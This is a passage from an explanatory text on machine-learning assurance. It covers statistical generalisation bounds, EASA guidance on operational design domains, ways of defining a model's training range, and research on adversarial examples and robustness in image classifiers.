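A network with a vacuous bound may still generalise well, because the bound covers every distribution and every model in the family, including the worst. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too large unless an unreasonable amount of data is available. It allows applicants to obtain a bound from a large test set instead, and a separate objective, LM-14, requires them to check any predicted bound against test data.

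### What a held-out test can establish

If the engineer finishes the model before looking at the test cases, the single-curve version of Hoeffding's inequality applies. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.01, the margin is

√[ ln(100) / 20,000 ] ≈ 0.015

With 99% confidence, the expected error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured error. The calculation does not depend on the model's size, so the same margin applies to a straight line and to a network with a billion parameters.

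The margin can be smaller still when errors are rare. The number of errors in a fixed number of independent cases follows a binomial distribution, which can be used to calculate the highest error rate still plausible given the result. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this method in *Bound to Disagree* and note that it gives the tightest possible limit of its kind. With 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the limit at 99% confidence is about 2.35%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.5%.

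Safety claims often concern very rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each case, its chance of passing n cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, an engineer needs this chance to be no more than 5% when p equals 1 in 100,000. That takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 474,000.

Pai uses a less demanding target for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment treats a missed warning as a minor failure. The target is a probability of at most 2 in 10,000 per flight that the learned component misses a sign. About 15,000 representative flights without a miss would support this at 95% confidence. The component uses a sequence of twelve images, so it can still detect a sign that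 the network misses in some of them.

An error rate per case also differs from the failure rate per hour that safety engineers usually want. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that fails on 1 obstacle in 1,000. In a city, with an obstacle every minute, it would fail 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with the same accuracy but an obstacle every hour, it would fail once every 1,000 hours.

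### Similar cases and similar losses

A test can show that a model generalises, but not why. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) offers an explanation that also connects generalisation to the everyday meaning of "robust". If a new case resembles a training case, a robust learning algorithm should produce a model that performs about equally well on both.

To make this exact, they divide the space of possible examples into K separate cells, fixed without looking at the training data. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example and another possible example lie in the same cell, the model's losses on them differ by at most ε. If no loss exceeds M and the n training examples are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − δ

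|expected error − empirical error| ≤ ε + M √[ (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ]

The square-root part, with its factor M, is the sampling term.

For the stopping-distance model, the speeds from 5 to 30 m/s could be divided into 100 cells, each 0.25 m/s wide. The run at 17.3 m/s would share a cell with recorded runs at 17.4 m/s. The loss is now the error in metres, divided by ten and capped at 1. If the slope of the fitted curve stays within 0.4 metres per m/s of the true slope, the error changes by at most 0.1 m across a cell, so ε is 0.01. With 100,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is about 0.04. The average error on new runs would therefore exceed the average on the recorded runs by at most about half a metre. Only the speeds need dividing here, because speed fixes the distance on a dry road. In general, Xu and Mannor also divide the outputs, which takes more cells.

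Both errors are weighted averages of the loss in each cell. The expected error weights each cell by its true probability, and the empirical error weights it by its share of the training examples. Replacing the true probabilities with those shares changes the expected error by at most M times the total difference between them, since no loss exceeds M. The remaining gap comes from differences in loss between training examples and other examples in the same cell, which are at most ε by assumption. A standard inequality limits the chance that the probabilities and shares differ by a total of λ or more to 2ᴷ e^(−nλ²/2). Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root.

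The condition on similar losses does not apply to cells with no training examples, so the model's loss there could be as high as M. The theorem still holds because a cell that received none of 100,000 independent examples is likely to have low probability, and the sampling term allows for the probability it does have. The model therefore does not need to perform well in an empty cell, provided that new inputs rarely fall there.

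The theorem is weak in practice because the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the model also took road temperature and tyre wear as inputs, and the engineer divided each of the three inputs into 100 intervals. There would be a million cells, and with 100,000 examples the sampling term would be 3.7, even though the loss can't exceed 1. A photograph has thousands of inputs, so it would require far more cells. Using fewer, larger cells shrinks the sampling term, but the examples in each cell then have less in common, which makes ε larger.

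Still, the theorem helps explain what generalisation depends on. Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of their condition is necessary and sufficient for an algorithm to generalise as the amount of data grows. An algorithm that generalises must, in this weaker sense, treat most new cases much like the training cases they resemble. This is a good reason to count in-range generalisation as a kind of robustness, even though it concerns ordinary inputs.

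### Tighter bounds for large networks

Several groups have recently obtained useful error bounds for networks that older theory could not handle. Bazinet and colleagues use a simpler surrogate model whose expected error they can bound, then measure how often it disagrees with the large network on unlabelled inputs. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates.

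They tried this on ResNet-18, a common image network, with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's test error was 5.8%. The best bound was 17.4%, while a bound based on the size of the network's weights was about 4 × 10²¹%. The best surrogate was trained on a random part of the data, and the rest served as a held-out test, so much of the improvement came from testing rather than from a better measure of complexity.

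Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, describe each picture by its activations in the network's last hidden layer. A simple rule finds the training pictures with the most similar descriptions and gives the picture their majority label. To bound the error of a network trained on the whole dataset, they train a second network on four fifths of the data. They measure how often the simple rule is wrong on the remaining fifth and how often it disagrees with the second network. They then use fresh unlabelled pictures to measure how often the two networks disagree. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With an allowance for chance, they add up to a bound of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%.

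Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, also divide the input space into cells. Their bound depends on how the data are spread over the cells, and it can be calculated from the training set. They applied it to 30 networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, and every bound was non-vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues got a much weaker result with a bound of this type on CIFAR-10. Their bound on the error rate was 91%, while guessing among the ten classes gives an error rate of 90%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, which may account for much of the difference.

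| Work | Network and data | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour rule on DINOv2, ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| Than and Phan | Large Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 20% | 30% |

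The DINOv2 result is closer to its measured error because the network had finished training before the researchers used the labelled ImageNet pictures. They could therefore test the simple rule directly, without comparing several networks.

An engineer with plenty of labelled test data may not need these methods. An error of 4.3% on 10,000 fresh pictures gives a binomial limit of about 4.7% at 95% confidence, far below 12.4%. The newer bounds are more useful when labels are scarce, or for studying why networks generalise. Göring and colleagues, for example, penalised networks during training for giving pictures of the same class similar internal descriptions. The networks still fitted almost all their training data, but their accuracy on new pictures fell towards chance.

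Language models need a different approach because each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on the ones before it. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) use an inequality for dependent sequences in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They measure next-token prediction loss in nats, a logarithmic unit in which random guessing among 50,000 tokens scores about 11. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats and the expected loss is at most about 1.8 higher. For the Pythia family of models, the bound improved with model size when the amount of training text grew in proportion.

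The guarantee applies to a compressed version of each model and to its predictions of the next token in contexts from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover whole new sequences, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these results bound the average error, which can be low even when the model fails completely on a small group. Suppose 0.5% of braking runs are at speeds between 29 and 30 m/s, and the model is wrong on all of them and on 1% of the others. Its overall error is about 1.5%. A test of 10,000 runs would produce about 150 errors, and the 50 or so from the fast runs would not stand out in that total. The bound on the overall error would be correct, but the model would be useless at the speeds where a wrong distance is most dangerous. Similarly, a pedestrian detector could miss every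 wheelchair user and still score well if few people in its data used wheelchairs.

These inputs are inside the training range, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily change the model's behaviour on them. The remedy is to measure the error on the group separately, which requires someone to think of the group beforehand. Only the group's own cases count towards this measurement, so if the model had been right on all 50 fast runs, the engineer could claim with 95% confidence only that its error rate on fast runs was below about 6%.

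Such failures are a realistic possibility. Than and Phan observe that the errors of large networks tend to concentrate in particular regions of the input space. When those regions contain little of the data, one would expect the overall error to be low. Xu and Mannor also prove a version of their theorem for quantiles, such as the loss that 95% of cases stay below. With 100 cells, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this version can limit the loss for at most about 96% of cases. It gives no limit for the worst 4%, which could include all the fast runs.

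The i.i.d. assumption is the other main limitation. Finzi and colleagues relax the independence part for text, and Xu and Mannor relax it for certain sequences in which each example depends on the one before, but new cases must still come from the same source as the training data. EASA describes the expected error in its formula as the error in operation, which is right only if the deployment distribution matches the training distribution. It therefore asks applicants to verify that their test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions for which the component is designed. Covering every condition is not quite enough, because the average error also depends on how often each condition occurs. Delseny and colleagues expect performance to be worse in operation than on the dataset, because real life is more varied.

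Göring and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not certify overall safety in deployment or robustness, by which they mean something other than in-range generalisation. They do describe it as extending to distribution shift, citing results for ImageNet-V2, a later collection of pictures in the same 1,000 categories. The bound for their best network on ImageNet-V2 is 43.0%. But they took both the reference pictures and the test pictures from the new collection, so this is a separate guarantee for a separate distribution and could not have been derived from the 23.1% for ImageNet.

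## Where the training range ends, and how it differs from the set of valid inputs

The training range of the stopping-distance model is easy to state only because speed is its single input. Suppose the engineer adds the depth of water on the road and records new runs, in which the test drivers go as fast as they dare. They reach 30 m/s on a dry road, 14 m/s in 2 mm of water and only 5 m/s in 5 mm. At a depth of w millimetres, their speed stays within 1 m/s of

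v = 5 + (5 − w)²

The speeds still run from about 5 to 30 m/s and the depths from 0 to 5 mm, but nobody drove at 28 m/s in 4 mm of water, or at any similar combination of speed and depth. Whether that input is in the training range depends on how the engineer draws the boundary, and there are at least five ways to draw it.

### Five ways to draw the boundary

The simplest boundary is a box that runs from the minimum to the maximum of each input. It includes 28 m/s in 4 mm of water because some drivers went that fast and others drove in water that deep, even though nobody did both at once.

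The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the runs on a chart of speed against water depth. It contains every weighted average of the training inputs, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "interpolation" for predictions inside the hull. If weights may also be negative, the averages fill the whole line, plane or space in which the data lie. Predictions there but outside the hull are extrapolation, and predictions beyond it are hyperpolation. The original braking runs all had a water depth of zero, so 60 m/s on a dry road is extrapolation from them. Any wet road is hyperpolation, because every weighted average of dry runs has a water depth of zero.

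For the new runs, the upper edge of the convex hull is a straight line from 30 m/s on a dry road to 5 m/s in 5 mm of water. In 4 mm of water, the hull therefore ends at about 10 m/s, and 28 m/s is far outside it. But in 2 mm, the hull extends to about 20 m/s, although nobody drove faster than 15 m/s at that depth. This is because the highest speeds in the data follow a curve that dips below the straight line, and the hull includes the area between them.

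The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs the distribution can produce. In this example, it is the narrow strip within 1 m/s of the curve, so it also excludes 18 m/s in 2 mm. An engineer with a finite sample never knows the support exactly, and it can be too large to be useful. If the speeds followed a normal distribution, whose bell curve never reaches zero, the support would include every speed, even 60 m/s.

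A density threshold avoids this by keeping only the regions where inputs are common enough, such as the densest region that holds 99% of the probability. If the drivers rarely met deep water, the threshold might exclude 6 m/s in 4.5 mm, which is within the support. But density depends on how the inputs are recorded. When speeds are spread evenly between 5 and 30 m/s, they all have the same density. If the engineer records the square of the speed instead, the density at the fast end is a sixth of that at the slow end, and a threshold would cut off the fastest runs first.

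The fifth boundary is based on a surface that the data lie close to and that has fewer dimensions than the input space. In the example, this surface is the curve, which has one dimension because the depth practically fixes the speed. An input is in range if it is close to the curve. The idea matters more for photographs, since a grid of randomly coloured pixels looks like static and practically never like a street. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the manifold hypothesis, the general claim that many kinds of natural data occupy such surfaces and leave most of the surrounding space empty.

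| Input | Box | Convex hull | Support | Density threshold | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m/s in 4 mm | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Far away |
| 18 m/s in 2 mm | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside | Far away |
| 6 m/s in 4.5 mm | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Close |

The choice of boundary matters when a computer searches for the input with the best predicted result, such as the concrete mix with the greatest predicted strength. The search can settle on a mix far from the data, where the model wrongly predicts an excellent result. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) compares boundaries that keep the search close to the data. (The term "validity domain" here refers to closeness to the data, not to a specification.) In problems with known answers, a convex hull drawn around the inputs and outputs together generally gave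 the smallest prediction errors. The paper also describes a version that enlarges the hull by a fixed margin, because the plain hull may be far too strict when there are many inputs.

### The convex hull with many inputs

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 input variables, a new example almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. Part of their evidence is a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. That threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and about 10¹¹⁵ for the 784 pixels of an image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, so these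 figures only indicate the scale.

This is because high-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. If the radius shrinks by 5%, a disc keeps 90% of its area, but a 100-dimensional ball keeps only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of its volume. A picture lies outside the hull whenever some weighted sum of its pixels is higher than for every training picture. With hundreds of pixels, there are so many possible sums that a new picture is almost certain to exceed every training picture on at least one of them.

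Balestriero and colleagues also tested real pictures. They used ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, to turn each picture into 512 numbers, then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the share of test pictures that fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

| Pictures | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
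| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The share also fell exponentially as the patches of raw pixels taken from each picture grew larger. Having the data on a low-dimensional surface did not help if the surface was curved. In a simulation with all the data on a single bent line, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the line. The wet-road runs are a small-scale example, since they follow a one-dimensional curve but have a two-dimensional hull.

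Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models with excellent results constantly extrapolate, so whether an input lies inside or outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will perform. They call for geometric definitions of extrapolation that better match performance.

One reply is that the hull is the wrong boundary. The error bounds for in-range generalisation apply to new examples from the training distribution, whether or not those examples lie in the hull. The bounds can therefore cover a new MNIST digit that lies outside it.

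Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, makes the reply with experiments. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and looked at the last hidden layer, where each picture becomes 128 numbers. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed the 128 from them. With eight numbers, and sometimes with four, the first network could use the reconstruction to classify about as accurately as before. In that smaller space, the great majority of test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures.

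Balestriero and colleagues had already raised an objection to compression in general that applies to this result. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common techniques. Many corners then appeared to be surrounded by others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression did preserve what the network needed for classification, but some of the test pictures may be inside the hull only because of the compression.

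His second finding is more convincing. With 16 numbers, about half the test pictures fell outside the hull, so he could compare them with the pictures inside. Distance to the nearest training picture predicted errors much better than hull membership did. Pictures far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside the hull, and those just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. Distance also predicted errors in the original 128 numbers, where compression could not explain the result. The main exceptions were simple networks on CIFAR-10, which classified poorly anyway.

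Other work also favours measuring closeness to the training data over checking membership of its convex hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that CIFAR-10 test pictures lie outside the training hull but not too far from it, at a distance of about 27% of the hull's diameter. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) measures the similarity of two pictures by whether adjusting a network's parameters for one would also change its output for the other. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on printed ones, greater similarity to the training data went with higher accuracy.

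Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since most predictions can be extrapolation from the hull and still be close to interpolation along the surface. The disagreement is then largely about the word "extrapolation". But the hull is less useful to engineers, because it excludes practically every new picture and so can't separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

Closeness to the training data is also difficult to use as a test, because someone must decide how to measure it. Two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel if the camera moves slightly, so researchers prefer to compare the features that a network has learned. But a network that has learned to ignore wheelchairs will produce similar features for a street with a wheelchair user and a street without one. The measured boundary of the training range therefore depends partly on the model whose limits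 it is supposed to mark.

### Writing the range down

An engineer who needs approval for a product has to specify its operating conditions, not just point to the data. The usual document is the operational design domain (ODD), which for the stopping-distance component might list dry and wet asphalt, speeds from 5 to 30 m/s and water up to 5 mm deep.

EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system operates, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for a refined version that applies to the component containing machine learning. (Carmakers normally use "ODD" for the whole vehicle.) The component's ranges may be narrower than the system's, to keep the model where it performs well, or occasionally wider, to give it extra training data. EASA also asks for parameters that matter only to the component, such as a camera's contrast or the blur caused by vibration.

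Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, illustrate the levels with a component for take-off. Its domain covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data from take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A take-off from an airport below sea level is therefore within the component's domain but outside the model's range, and something other than the model must handle it. The written domain may also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so unless the designers meant to exclude them, the domain omits speeds the component needs to handle, and someone will discover this in operation.

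Once the ODD is defined, the engineer can check whether the data fill it. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes, with as many intervals for each parameter as the application needs, and count the data points in each box. In the wet-road example, steps of 5 m/s in speed and 1 mm in depth give 25 boxes. The curve passes through nine of them, and the other 16 are empty or nearly empty, including the one for 25 to 30 m/s in 4 to 5 mm of water. Checking only the minimum and maximum of each input would not reveal that gap.

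The engineer can either fill an empty box with more test runs or exclude it from the ODD. A test run at 28 m/s in 4 mm of water would be dangerous. The ODD can exclude the box by, for example, lowering the permitted speed as the water gets deeper. EASA allows this kind of limit, where the range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

Like Xu and Mannor's cells, the boxes soon become too numerous to fill. Ten parameters with ten intervals each make ten billion boxes. EASA therefore expects engineers to combine several methods and use a good deal of expert judgement. One alternative to counting boxes is to project the data onto two or three dimensions and look for gaps in the plot, although a gap can disappear in the projection.

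### A collision-avoidance example

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, work through the whole procedure at the German Aerospace Center, using the example of PyCASX, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. Existing systems of this kind look up their advice in tables that are too large for current aircraft computers, so PyCASX uses neural networks to compress them.

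The first step is a concept of operations, which describes in ordinary language who uses the system, where and for what purpose. PyCASX is a last resort for pilots in European airspace, and both aircraft must broadcast their positions.

The second step turns this description into an operational domain. The domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots, and rates of climb or descent up to 5,000 feet per minute. It excludes adverse weather.

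Next, the engineers split the system into three functions: detecting other aircraft, working out whether a collision is near and what to do about it, and alerting the pilot. Only the second uses machine learning, with one network giving vertical advice and another giving horizontal advice. The networks learn from different data, so each needs its own ODD.

For the vertical network, the engineers check whether each condition in the operational domain matters. They remove latitude and longitude, and replace altitude with the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, which is all the network needs. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the network looks 60 seconds ahead, they can close a gap of up to 10,000 feet, so the range becomes −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The engineers then add conditions that were missing at the system level, such as errors in the satellite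 position and the time a pilot takes to react.

The final ODD has 16 attributes for each network. An earlier ODD for the same task, from the European research project MLEAP, had six ranges. It did not mention the type of aircraft, so data from helicopters would have satisfied it, although the system is meant for aeroplanes.

The longer list is still incomplete. It sets the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds and assumes no satellite error. Earlier research made the same assumption about reaction time, but if taken literally, it puts every real pilot outside the ODD. The table also has a column for each attribute's distribution, but the engineers could fill it in only for constants because they had not yet collected the data. The bounds on expected error depend on these distributions.

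Werner and colleagues also acknowledge that their table can't make one range depend on another. It can only list the ranges separately, so together they form a box. For the wet-road example, such a table would allow speeds up to 30 m/s and water depths up to 5 mm, and therefore 28 m/s in 4 mm of water.

### What a list of conditions leaves out

This approach suits collision avoidance because a few numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft. It is harder to apply to images. An ODD for a pedestrian detector can list the light, the weather and the distance to the pedestrian, but two photographs may match on all three even though one shows a man in a coat and the other shows a man carrying a mattress. EASA concedes that such parameters may be "too shallow" for images and that nobody can list every possible background.

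Kaakai and colleagues call data a "novelty" if they satisfy every parameter of an ODD but would fall outside it if it included one more. The man with the mattress is a novelty if the training pictures contain nobody carrying large objects. Someone can add "carried objects" to the ODD after the detector misses him, but the next novelty will need a different parameter.

The same problem arises with text. A description might specify English tax questions of up to 200 words without covering slang, sarcasm or questions that rest on a false assumption. For images and text, a written ODD therefore describes where a product is meant to work better than it describes where the training data end. Automatic methods try to find where the training data end by using the data.

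### Valid inputs and familiar inputs

An input can be valid or invalid under the specification, and inside or outside the training range, which gives four cases. The examples below again use the model whose only input is speed.

| Case | Example | What the specification requires | What the training data offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and in range | 17.3 m/s | A stopping distance | Many similar runs |
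| Valid and out of range | 60 m/s on a test track | A stopping distance | No similar runs |
| Invalid and out of range | −4 m/s | A fault report | No similar runs |
| Invalid but common in the training data | −1 m/s, the sensor's code for "no reading" | A fault report | Many runs with a false speed |

The last case is easy to overlook. Suppose the speed sensor dropped out on 3% of the recorded runs and wrote −1 each time, while a separate instrument measured the stopping distance correctly. If nobody removes those runs, the model learns a prediction for −1 like any other input. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average stopping distance over the affected runs, which is about 26 m if their true speeds were spread evenly between 5 and 30 m/s.

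If the test data contain the same fault, the test will confirm that 26 m is the best single answer for −1. But a car travelling at 30 m/s when its sensor fails needs 65.5 m to stop. A one-line range check would catch the −1, but a check for unfamiliar inputs would not, because −1 is one of the most common values in the data.

Data cleaning can make the problem harder to see. EASA's guidance mentions deleting rows with missing values or filling the gaps, generally with the average. Here, filling the gaps would replace each −1 with 17.5 m/s. Runs at different speeds would then have the same ordinary value, and no range check could find them. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "inliers", meaning erroneous data that lie inside the ODD because someone handled them incorrectly, for example by confusing units. They warn that inliers are hard to tell from correct data.

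Whether an input is valid therefore depends on the specification, and whether it is familiar depends on the data set. The Ariane 5 accident is an example of the first dependence, because a velocity that was normal for the rocket was too large for one conversion in its software. Either property can change without the other. If the engineer records braking runs at around 60 m/s and retrains the model, that speed becomes familiar, but it was already valid. If the manufacturer instead limits the car to 50 m/s and rewrites the specification to match, a reading of 60 m/s becomes invalid even though the recorded runs have not changed.

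## Other definitions of robustness in machine learning

Many researchers would not call a model robust just because it predicts well within its training range. They more often use the word for local stability, which means that a model's output stays the same when someone changes an input slightly. In symbols, a model f is locally stable at an input x if

f(x + r) = f(x) for every r with ‖r‖ < ε

Here r is the change to the input, ‖r‖ is its size, and ε is a limit that the engineer chooses. For a photograph, r is a list of changes to pixel values. Its size may be the largest change to any one pixel or the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of values. Local stability covers faint noise but not a second photograph of the same street, because even a slight camera movement changes most pixels.

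A definition that requires equal outputs suits models that output labels. For stopping distances, the definition needs a tolerance, because the true distance grows by 0.44 m when the speed rises from 30 to 30.1 m/s. The engineer could require the prediction to change by no more than a metre when the speed changes by less than 0.1 m/s.

### Accurate but unstable

Stability and accuracy are separate properties. The model that always predicts 30 m is stable but nearly always wrong. A model can also be accurate but unstable. Suppose a model predicts the right distance except in bands of speed 0.001 m/s wide, spaced 0.1 m/s apart, where it predicts 0 m. The bands cover 1% of the range, so if speeds are spread evenly, the model is wrong on 1% of new runs. But every speed is within 0.1 m/s of a band, so the model is not stable at any speed.

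Small changes to a picture can also make an image network mislabel it. An input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error is called an adversarial example. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 that labelled 91.80% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. They then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of each picture in the direction that raised the network's loss, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell to 5.39%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a limit of 4, it fell from 74.72% to zero.

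Researchers don't agree on why such small changes work. One explanation, which *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) mentions, is that networks respond too linearly to their inputs. Suppose a network adds up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If every number moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.017. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by 0.96, about 55 times as much. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

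Freiesleben and Grote report that a different explanation dominates recent research. According to this explanation, networks learn every pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that people can't perceive. Those patterns make a network accurate on new pictures from the training distribution, but they also make it unstable, because attacks alter them.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it raised accuracy under attack from 5.39% to 50.18% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 91.80% to 80.72%. Retraining therefore improved local stability but worsened in-range generalisation, and an engineer would choose between the two networks according to which property was needed.

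### Whether adversarial examples lie in the training range

Failing on adversarial examples counts against a model's in-range generalisation only if the examples lie inside the training range. In that case, the failures are ordinary errors on inputs that a normal test set rarely contains.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* argues that "out-of-distribution" describes a single image poorly, and instead considers whether an altered image still lies on the surface that natural data occupy. This is the surface-based boundary of the training range. On the wet-road chart, the combinations of speed and water depth that drivers met lie along a curve, so the training data show how the answer changes along the curve but provide little evidence about what happens off it. Photographs have far more directions that lead off the surface than the chart does.

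Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued in 2019 that ordinary adversarial examples leave this surface. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), they regarded those that stay on it as generalisation errors. They used artificial data, for which they knew the true surface, and small image datasets, for which they approximated it with a generative model, a network that turns a short code into a picture. Networks that were stable on the surface tended to generalise well. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* proposes that a network's decision boundary, where its label changes, runs close to the data surface and bends in shallow dimples around the training pictures, so a short step off the surface is enough to cross the boundary.

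Xiao and colleagues doubt that leaving the surface is the main problem. They repeated their search on the codes of a generative model instead of on pixels, so that the model could produce every altered picture. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 3.41%, slightly below the 5.39% from the ordinary search, though on MNIST the ordinary search lowered accuracy more. As they acknowledge, a small change to a code can change the picture a great deal, so this experiment doesn't measure local stability.

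Their other experiment limited the size of the change. They calculated the directions in which pictures of each class vary most and least, and let the search use only some of the 3,072 directions. A larger network's accuracy fell from 92.14% to 12% when the search used the 500 directions of greatest variation, and to 22% with the 500 of least variation. Both kinds of change greatly reduced accuracy, but those that resemble natural variation reduced it more. The comparison is imperfect because these directions define a flat space, and a straight step can leave a curved surface.

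Training against one kind of change gave little protection against the other. The network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified only 8.51% of those from the generative model correctly, and the one trained on generated examples classified only 3.21% of the ordinary ones correctly. Training on both gave partial protection against each. On ImageNet it also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 74.72% to 77.96%, so the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not inevitable.

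The dispute remains open because nobody knows the true surface for photographs. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) summarises later theoretical work that links vulnerability to the gap between the dimension of the surface and that of the input space, which supports the view that directions off the surface matter. But *When adversarial examples are excusable* notes that defences built on that view have a poor record.

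The in-range guarantee can fail under attack even if every input is in the training range, because an attacker changes how often each input occurs. In the model with narrow bands, every bad speed lies between 5 and 30 m/s, and the expected error of 1% is correct for runs from the training distribution. Someone who could choose the speeds would choose the bad ones, and the model would then fail every time.

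### Why stability cannot hold everywhere

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that engineers cannot make any useful behaviour of a model stable at every realistic input by removing the unstable inputs. The proof assumes that a trustworthy behaviour must be stable within a fixed distance ε wherever the model shows it. It also assumes that the realistic inputs are connected, meaning that any of them can change gradually into any other without becoming unrealistic on the way.

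Speeds from 5 to 30 m/s are connected in this sense. Suppose a dashboard light comes on when the stopping distance exceeds 50 m, which happens at 26.2 m/s on a dry road. Suppose also that "light off" counts as trustworthy only if, whenever the light is off at one speed, it is also off at every speed less than 0.1 m/s away. The light is off at 5 m/s, so it must be off at 5.05 m/s, then at 5.10 m/s, and after 500 such steps at 30 m/s, even though the car needs 65.5 m to stop at that speed. A behaviour satisfies this requirement only if the component shows it at every speed or at none.

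The philosopher Timothy Williamson used a similar chain to argue that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it. He considered someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up gradually until noon. In Hornischer's chain, however, the requirement fails because the light has an exact threshold, not because of vagueness.

For pictures, the assumption of connected inputs is easier to doubt. If no realistic picture lies between a picture of a cat and one of a truck, the pictures form separate clusters, and a network can give each cluster its own label. The chain argument then rules out a change of label only within a cluster. But many tasks have no such gaps. For example, a handwritten 1 can change gradually into a 7.

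Hornischer's main theorem does without connected inputs and without any particular measure of similarity. It uses four principles:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the model into it with a small change.

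Together they imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no boundary anywhere. Suppose the light coming on is trustworthy, and that at some speed the light is off but a small change would turn it on. Then "cannot be tricked" is absent at that speed. The fourth principle makes "cannot be tricked" a trustworthy behaviour, so the third requires a speed at which it is robustly absent. At that speed and all similar ones, the light would be off but a small change would turn it on. So the light would be off at every similar speed and also on at one of them, which is a contradiction. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox from the theory of knowledge, which shows that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

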